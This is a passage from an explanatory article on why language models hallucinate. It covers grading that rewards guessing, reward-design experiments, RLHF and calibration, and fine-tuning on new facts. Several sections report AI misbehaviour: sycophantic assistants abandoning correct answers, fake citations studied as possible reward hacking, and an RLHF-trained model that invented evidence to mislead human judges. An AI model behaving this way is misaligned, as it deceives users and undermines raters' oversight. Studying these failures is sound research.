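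In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so the results do not fit a simple preference for famous names. Hu and colleagues think the cause is a more specific link, such as one between a scientist and an award or institution.

A wrong choice between Einstein and Witten is a false answer but hard to call a fabrication, because the prompt supplied both names and the model had no option to decline. The error is closer to a misapplied fact, or what Kim and colleagues call a semantic illusion. Hu and colleagues say that TrapQA does not test open-ended invention or failures to abstain. A model that declined every question whose facts it lacked could still make many of the errors in TrapQA, because it has the facts for those questions.

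## Do models invent answers because guessing is rewarded?

A model may answer even when it has some signal that it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. A student who leaves an exam question blank gets no points, while one who guesses might get lucky, so students guess and sometimes bluff. Most tests of language models are scored the same way. On this account, errors first arise in pretraining, and grading explains why they survive post-training. People also learn outside school that making things up has consequences, whereas models, as Kalai and colleagues put it in the 2025 preprint, are always in "test-taking" mode.

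### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Under binary grading, a correct answer earns one point, and errors and abstentions both earn zero. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected scores are

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

Guessing therefore scores higher on average than declining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. On 10,000 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that always names a date will get about 27 right, and one that always declines will get none.

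The general proof assumes that the grader accepts at least one answer, but the model doesn't know which. If there are finitely many possible answers, at least one has some chance of being right and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining. This holds whatever the model believes about the question. The proof shows that guessing maximizes the expected score, but not that training finds this strategy or that developers train models to maximize such scores.

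In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards to find out how common binary grading is. The benchmarks included multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics, software repairs and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Nine used binary grading. The exception was WildBench, in which another model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way scores 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6. So "I don't know" may score lower than a made-up answer on WildBench too.

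Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some less prominent tests do reward abstention. One describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Binary grading also suits some tasks better than others. In the software benchmark, a repair either passes the tests or fails them, and a failed attempt isn't necessarily a false claim. Jackson and colleagues make a similar distinction in the launch announcement for AA-Omniscience. They say that attempts that might not work can be useful in coding, but that a model should never make up facts.

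### Charging for wrong answers

Subtracting points for errors changes which model scores higher. The table lists the SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini that Kalai and colleagues published in OpenAI's companion article, and adds a score that subtracts one point per error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without penalty | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
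| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 |

The newer model now wins easily, although a model that declined every question would score zero and beat both.

The size of the penalty determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If an error costs L points, the expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty should therefore be

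L = t/(1 − t)

This gives a penalty of 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The preprint prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams for people, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, use such penalties.

Kalai and colleagues' proposal differs from earlier penalties because it would state the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric, and would have mainstream benchmarks do this instead of leaving it to special hallucination tests. They want the penalty stated because how confident a model should be before answering depends on the situation. A wrong expansion of an acronym matters less than a wrong weight limit for a lift. Stating the threshold lets one model adapt to every penalty, whereas otherwise a cautious model will score best under some penalties and a bold model under others.

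In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried to reduce hallucination by having each model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system replied "I don't know".

| Model | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, with check | Score with a stated one-point penalty, alone | Score with a stated one-point penalty, with check |
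|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 14 | 17 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models based on accuracy alone, but adopt it for all four based on the penalized score. The check helped even when the researchers applied the one-point penalty without telling the models, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the developer's choice. The researchers also report a gain under an open rubric with no penalty, but there the system picked the better of the two answers and never abstained, so the result doesn't show that abstaining is compatible with high accuracy.

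Without the check, stating the one-point penalty in the question raised GPT-5's score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But when the stated penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model the penalty for an error is therefore not enough to make it cautious. Its training may have left it with a strong habit of answering, or it may overestimate its chance of being right, and this experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

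### A leaderboard that penalizes guesses

AA-Omniscience takes a point off for each wrong answer and tells models to answer only if they are confident. Jackson and colleagues calculate its main score as

index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers, p the number of partly correct ones, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions. At its launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, ahead of models that knew more but guessed more. A model that declined every question would have come fourth, a weakness that Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

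Later that month, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with 13 points. According to The Decoder, its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its higher score therefore came from more correct answers rather than less guessing. Even with a penalty of one point per error, a model that nearly always guesses can rank first if it gets enough answers right.

A year later, different models ranked first on accuracy and net score. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in November 2026, at 68%, but a net score of 46. The difference implies that, per 100 questions, it got about 22 wrong and declined or partly answered about 10. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions. A ranking by accuracy alone would therefore put Claude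 Fable 5.1 ahead, although it gave over four times as many wrong answers.

These figures cannot be compared directly with those from 2025, because version 1.1 of the test, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. The change lowered most models' net scores even though the models had not become worse.

### Changing only the reward

A training experiment can show that rewards cause guessing, which benchmark results can't do because the models differ in many other ways. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same small models with different rewards. Its method has a model answer each question several times, scores the answers, and reinforces those that score above the average for that question.

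With a binary reward, a correct answer gets +1, and errors and abstentions both get −1. If the model's attempts include an invented answer and an "I don't know" but no correct answer, they all get the same score, so training favors neither response. If one attempt is correct, the abstention scores below the average and training discourages it. A three-way reward gives 0 for an abstention, so "I don't know" scores higher than a false answer but lower than a correct one.

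The table gives average percentages over four sets of questions, which the models answered without documents. It also includes fine-tuning, which used no reward and trained the models to reproduce correct answers.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning on answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
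| Llama 3.1 8B | Three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None added | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning on answers | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Binary reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Three-way reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

This is the best evidence for the incentive account. The binary reward nearly eliminated abstention, and the three-way reward made it common. But with the three-way reward, Llama gave about six fewer right answers per 100 questions than with the binary reward, and Qwen gave ten fewer.

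Fine-tuning complicates this explanation because it made both models guess even more than the binary reward did, although nobody was scoring their answers. Every training example contained an answer, so the models learned to always give one. Changing the scoring without changing the examples would not remove this cause of guessing.

Other experiments also show that rewards affect abstention, but that the effect is hard to control. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3, Qwen3 4B declined 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. With the same reward, the smaller Granite 3.3 2B declined every question. On open-ended questions, the reward alone failed because the model so rarely said "I don't know" that training had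 little to reinforce.

*KARL* (2026) describes how a three-way reward can make a model abstain too often. Early in training, the model produces only wrong answers and abstentions on many questions, so the reward pushes it towards abstaining before it has found answers it could get right. Once it always abstains, all its attempts get the same score and learning stops. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

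Better rewards may partly avoid this drawback. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full credit for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and limited how far training could move the model from its original behaviour. After this training, Qwen3 8B declined to answer 55% of the questions in one set about little-known subjects, but it kept its original accuracy when required to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty also trains a model for only one level of caution. Its method trains a single model to follow whatever confidence target the user states, the skill that open rubrics are meant to measure.

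### Do rewards explain fake citations?

Invented references are a good test of the incentive account because the singleton rate explains them poorly. An answer with a fake citation looks as well supported as one with a real citation until someone checks. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether models invent references because training rewards answers that look well sourced. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it is meant to measure.

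Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis in advance, then put 900 questions to 12 open models. The questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. In each field, a third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about obscure works, and a third had no real work to cite. The models came from three families, each with a base model and models from three later stages of post-training. Every model answered each question under four prompts. The first was neutral, the second asked for at least two citations, the third said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and the fourth asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources.

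On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fake citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% after post-training. Most of the increase appeared after the first stage, in which models imitate example answers, and the last stage added nothing measurable. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models on answers alone. But the low figure for base models doesn't mean they were careful, since one of them gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its post-trained version.

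The main prediction about post-training failed. Naboulsi expected the increase to be steepest for obscure works, where a model is unlikely to remember the reference and has the most to gain from making one up, but it was not clearly steeper there. With 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three models raised this to 83%, and the estimated increase was then slightly less steep for obscure works.

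The prompts had the clearest effect. When asked for citations, post-trained models gave fake ones in 74% of their answers, up from 34% with the neutral prompt. The base models' rate fell from 9% to 1%, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two groups' changes. Length doesn't explain this, since post-trained models fabricated 28 points more often when asked for citations than when asked for a longer answer. With all 15 models, this difference was still 41.5 points. However, the one base model added, Qwen2.5 72B, also fabricated more when asked for citations, so the fall doesn't apply to base models in general.

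Naboulsi also trained a classifier on the internal activity of one of the smaller models, and it distinguished the model's fake citations from its real ones with an AUROC of 0.89. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations. So the activity contains information about which citations are fake, but this isn't a general signal of truth, and it doesn't show that the model knows it is making something up.

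In the last experiment, Naboulsi tested what a careless grader would reward by training a simple scorer on surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the author names looked plausible, but not on whether the works existed. The scorer rated the finished model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, about the same as chance. Such a grader therefore rewards models for citing more, not for making their fake citations more convincing.

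Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. A model trained to follow instructions may invent citations when asked for them and it has none, even if training never rewarded fake ones. Only an experiment that changes the reward could distinguish between these explanations. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because Naboulsi alone labeled the citations used to check the automatic judge, and the judge identified only 78% of those labeled fake. The study included no closed models such as ChatGPT or Claude.

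### Is the cause deeper than incentives?

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer has to keep producing text, and that it represents how words occur together rather than how the world is. Nothing inside it, they say, corresponds to not knowing, so when it has seen little training text on a subject, it fills the gap with plausible text. On their view, rewards can change how the model words its answers but can't give it a basis for deciding when to abstain.

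Their evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured database and blocks any it can't confirm. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, no false answers got through. But the oracle would block false answers whatever caused them, so its success isn't evidence for or against incentives as the cause. Testing that would require changing the reward, as Wei and colleagues did.

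The claim that a transformer cannot decline to answer also conflicts with the evidence. A transformer can produce "I don't know" like any other sequence of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov rightly reply that this is only a learned pattern of words, but the pattern is useful if it appears mainly when the model would otherwise be wrong. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, Llama's wrong answers fell by 33 percentage points under the three-way reward, while its right answers fell by only one. Random refusals would have removed far more right answers. Ferrando and colleagues also found internal signals that make it hard to argue that models have no trace of the gaps in their knowledge.

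Ackermann and Emanuilov have a stronger argument when they say that incentives can't supply missing facts or make a model's judgment reliable. Llama still answered a fifth of the questions wrong after training with the three-way reward. A penalty also wouldn't stop errors that a model is confident about, such as giving Chicago as Obama's birthplace. If the model treats that answer as 95% likely to be right, answering is still the better choice even with a nine-point penalty for being wrong.

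### Would users accept more abstentions?

Another objection is that people don't want a chatbot that often says "I don't know". If so, companies would have a commercial reason to train models to guess even if every benchmark penalized errors. Incentives could still explain the guessing, but new scoring rules couldn't remove the incentive created by customer demand.

Abstaining withholds some useful answers. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly with no special instructions and 46% when told to make its best guess. A user who can easily check an answer might want those extra guesses.

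Other models gain much less from guessing. In the same paper, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong without special instructions. When told that only correct answers counted and that it should guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Guessing therefore added about six right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, which is worse for the user unless errors do almost no harm. These questions are also much harder than most of what people ask, so an assistant with the same habits would decline to answer less often in daily use.

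Even with open rubrics, a developer has to choose how confident an assistant should be before it answers users who don't state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely state one. The choice depends on what users want and how much harm an error would do.

### Did benchmarks make developers train models to guess?

The incentive account makes two causal claims. The first is that rewarding guesses makes models guess, and the training experiments support this claim well for small models. The second is that benchmark scores lead developers to choose such rewards, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

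Kalai and colleagues write that developers effectively optimize benchmark scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. Companies do publish these scores when they release models. Three of the paper's four authors have worked at OpenAI, so they may well know how such choices are made. But the paper describes this as general practice and doesn't trace any particular training decision to a benchmark. OpenAI's companion article also makes a weaker claim than many summaries of it do. It says that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations", but that most of them encourage guessing.

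Differences between companies suggest that benchmarks don't determine how often a model hallucinates. In November 2025, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5, although both companies faced the same public leaderboards. OpenAI itself released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which made fewer errors than o4-mini but had slightly lower accuracy. Developers can evidently accept a lower score to reduce errors.

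Leaderboards have since begun to change. For version 4.0 of its main index, Artificial Analysis dropped three accuracy tests and added AA-Omniscience, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Within a year, the hallucination rate of Google's models on AA-Omniscience fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The incentive account would predict this drop, but the questions and much else about the models also changed during that time. For a stronger test, a developer could train many versions of one model, select the best by accuracy and the best by a score that penalizes wrong answers, and compare how often the two make things up.

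## Does training on human feedback cure hallucination or add to it?

Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can mark down an invented reference, which the pretraining penalty cannot do, so RLHF seems likely to reduce hallucination. Critics reply that people like confident and agreeable answers, so RLHF teaches models to bluff. Evidence supports both views, largely because RLHF can reward quite different things.

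### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used human feedback to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. This first step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.

The contractors then ranked different answers to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

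P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if A leads by one point, it is 73%. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from moving too far from where it started.

Truth affects this process only through the contractors' choices. If a contractor can't tell that a thesis title is invented, and the answer containing it reads better, the reward model learns to score such answers higher. It also scores each answer as a whole, so a clear and friendly answer with one false date can score higher than a dull one with no false dates. The reward model also makes its own mistakes. When tested on contractors whose choices it had not learned from, it predicted about 70% of their preferences.

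### What it improved

InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it added unsupported information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On *TruthfulQA*, a test of common misconceptions, it gave true and informative answers about twice as often. However, a chart in the paper shows that models trained only on the first step, imitation, made things up even less often than the RLHF models. The fall from 41% to 21% is therefore poor evidence that reinforcement learning reduces hallucination.

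OpenAI had told the contractors to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. Rewarding humility had changed the model's tone without making it hedge reliably where it should.

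OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on internal tests of factual accuracy. That compares two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The *TruthfulQA* results are more useful because OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF improved its score greatly. However, OpenAI did not check whether the post-training data contained questions from the test.

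The same kind of training can also lower *TruthfulQA* scores. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) trained open models on general preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and their accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the test fell by 25% on average. Most of the fall came from supervised fine-tuning. The models and test format differed from OpenAI's, so we can't say exactly why the results went in opposite directions. But the results rule out the idea that RLHF makes models more truthful regardless of what the raters prefer.

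### What it did to calibration

GPT-4's calibration got worse during post-training. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Its exam scores stayed about the same, so the model had become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even when the reward is accurate. Suppose a model's evidence gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance. If the model picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but if it always picks A, it will be right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Consistent with this, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that models tend to be overconfident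 after post-training.

Some of the lost calibration is easy to recover. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but that raising its "temperature" setting to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tests. Raising the temperature flattens the model's probabilities without changing their order. With two possible answers, a setting of 2.5 turns a probability of 99% into 86%. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might do damage that this adjustment can't repair.

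Asking a large model to state its confidence can also help. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the probabilities GPT-4 stated in words were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a temperature adjustment.

The reward may not cause all of the overconfidence. According to work cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies the same answer.

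Worse calibration doesn't necessarily mean more hallucination, since a calibrated base model has to make errors about facts it has not seen. Kalai and Vempala interpret the GPT-4 result as a tradeoff in which post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. The evidence for this is indirect, since OpenAI measured calibration only on multiple-choice answers. In practice, worse calibration means that anyone who uses token probabilities to spot doubtful answers will miss more of them.

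### Do people prefer agreement to truth?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After each answer, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often apologised for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with false ones. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another test, the user's suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, even though the user said they were unsure.

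The assistants also went along with users who credited famous poems to the wrong poet, although they could name the right poet when asked. Better training data would not prevent these false statements, because the models already had the facts.

To find out whether human feedback was the cause, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 label the answers for 23 features, then used a statistical model to predict from those features which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than about six percentage points.

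The researchers also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each agreeable answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

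Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so that step can't be the only cause of its sycophancy. Some forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning. But two forms decreased when researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. When Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues compared the answers people preferred with those they rejected in three datasets, they therefore took into account whether the user's claim was valid (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026).

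| Preference data | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People preferred agreeable answers only slightly overall, and often when agreement was right. One worrying exception came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models' answers. When users there made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won 23 percentage points more often than it lost. In Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. The choice of raters and what they are asked to judge therefore affect whether preference data favour flattery.

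Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a clearer effect in models that were already trained. Placing a user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models. Better preference data would not necessarily remove this effect.

### Can RLHF teach models to mislead raters?

A more serious charge is that RLHF makes false answers harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Llama 2 to choose between two answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. They then gave 35 people three minutes per question to judge its answers. RLHF with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes did not make the model more accurate, but people accepted 70% of its wrong answers, up from 47% before RLHF. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including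 statistics.

These figures are a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the stories were cut so short in training that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

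Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the full stories, a newer model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward by becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they reran only one of the three original set-ups.

The flawed experiment still illustrates how training can go wrong when neither the model nor the grader has the facts. The situation is similar when a model doesn't know the title of an obscure thesis and the rater doesn't look it up. Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness, and those models misled people far less often.

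### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Supervised fine-tuning, the first step of RLHF, may also cause hallucination, because the people who write the example answers may include facts the model never learned in pretraining. Researchers including John Schulman, who helped develop InstructGPT, have suggested that imitating such answers teaches a model to state things it doesn't know.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They asked it thousands of factual questions, using ten prompts and many samples for each, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on facts it knew to different degrees and tested them on other questions. The table shows the percentage of right answers when training stopped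 at its best point, after 5–10 passes through the data, and when it ran for 50 passes.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Questions the base model knew well, stopped early | Questions the base model knew well, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
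| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Long training on unknown facts made the model fail nearly half of the questions it had known best. The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones. In mixed training sets, unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped early. Across these runs, a simple formula fitted the accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

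Here K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact therefore hurt the model about as much as learning to answer with a known fact helped it.

Later work confirmed the effect but suggests a different cause from the one Schulman proposed. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the effect in the open models Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. As a small Qwen model learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. When they trained it only on familiar facts, its accuracy did not show this drop.

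Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model made-up facts. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, the model made errors about real cities such as Milan. When the subjects had random codes instead of names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. If the cause were a general habit of answering without knowledge, the form of the name should not matter. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

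Penalizing the model for departing from its own earlier probabilities cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the harm is greatest when all facts of one type are new, such as every university in a set of biographies. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

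These experiments count an answer as a hallucination if the model gets wrong something it used to know, which is closer to forgetting. They leave open whether fine-tuning also makes models invent answers to questions they never knew the answer to. The TruthRL experiment is better evidence on that, because fine-tuning only on correct answers stopped the models from ever declining to answer. So Schulman may be right about guessing even if interference explains the forgetting.

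### Rewards that software can check

For mathematics, programming and some factual questions, developers can replace the human rater with software that checks the final answer. Reasoning models get much of their training this way. A model then gets no reward for arguing persuasively for a wrong answer. But if a right answer gets one point and anything else gets zero, guessing still scores better on average than declining to answer. The software also usually checks only the final answer, so a model isn't penalized for false statements in the reasoning that leads to a right one.

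OpenAI's 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini caused concern by showing that both hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures.

| Model | Right answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more true and more false ones. That can't fully explain the result for o4-mini, which got fewer answers right than o1. OpenAI noted that smaller models know less about the world. The three models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that reinforcement learning caused the increase in hallucination.

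Later reasoning models did not continue the trend. On SimpleQA, for example, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini. Training models to reason therefore does not have to produce a high hallucination rate.

Checkable rewards don't repair calibration by themselves, though. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on seven benchmark tasks using different methods. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by making the model more accurate, but left the underlying calibration problem in place. Supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration. For the mathematics and trivia tasks, it used correct answers the model had produced itself, so it did not have to teach the model unfamiliar facts.

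### Paying for honest confidence

Developers can also make confidence part of the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues trained a model to give an answer and a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the squared term is the same penalty that ConfidenceBench uses.

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is then

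p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the answer's true chance of being right, p, and that highest score is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.04 on average if the model says 20%, but −0.45 if it says 90%.

Some penalties for misplaced confidence lack this property. Suppose the reward were one point for a right answer plus the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. An honest 50% guess would then average about −0.19, so the model would do better to give an answer it knew to be false and state 0% confidence, which would earn zero.

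On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, ordinary reinforcement learning gave 63% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the new reward gave 62% and 0.03. Because the model still gives its best guess, it avoids much of the loss of right answers seen with rewards for abstention, but it also keeps producing false answers. If asked for a stranger's birthday, the model should name a date and say that the date is almost certainly wrong. That answer is not a hallucination under the strict definition, but it becomes one if an app shows the date and hides the probability.

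### Does caution carry over to long answers?

Most of this training uses short questions with one correct answer, but a biography may contain 20 claims. Declining to write it because one date is doubtful would be a poor response. A single confidence figure for the whole biography wouldn't help much either, because the reader wouldn't know which claims to doubt.

A model therefore has to leave out or qualify individual claims, which training on short questions doesn't directly teach. The model may instead learn a shallower habit. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence tended to cluster around a few values after fine-tuning, unless the researchers added noise to the training targets. A model can also look cautious by writing less, as the tuned diffusion model Dream did with only two claims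 per long answer.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trained a model on long answers. The model learned to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance", and was rewarded when someone reading its answer could give well-calibrated answers to related questions. Reinforcement learning with this reward improved both calibration and accuracy over supervised fine-tuning alone. This shows that models can learn to express doubt within a long answer, but not that training on short answers alone would teach them to do so.

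Human feedback is hardest to replace for long answers, because software has no single correct text to compare them with. Raters are also least likely to check every claim in a long answer. Collecting more comparisons from raters who don't check would only make the reward model better at predicting their unchecked opinions. Paying raters to verify claims, or rewarding statements of doubt that help the reader, would train a different behaviour with the same algorithm. Whether more RLHF reduces hallucination or adds to it therefore depends on what the developer rewards.

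## Do documents and web search solve the problem?

Better rewards can make a model more likely to answer "I don't know" when asked for the title of an obscure thesis, but they can't supply the title. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can, because a program fetches documents that may contain the answer and adds them to the prompt for the model to use. Chatbots that search the web and company assistants that look things up in internal manuals both work this way.

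If models hallucinate because facts are missing from their training text, retrieval should remove most of the problem. It should also make the remaining errors easier to catch, because the answer can link to its sources.

### From question to citation

Suppose a user has been chatting about Adam Kalai and asks, "What was his thesis called?" A typical system goes through six steps, and each can fail.

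| Step | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
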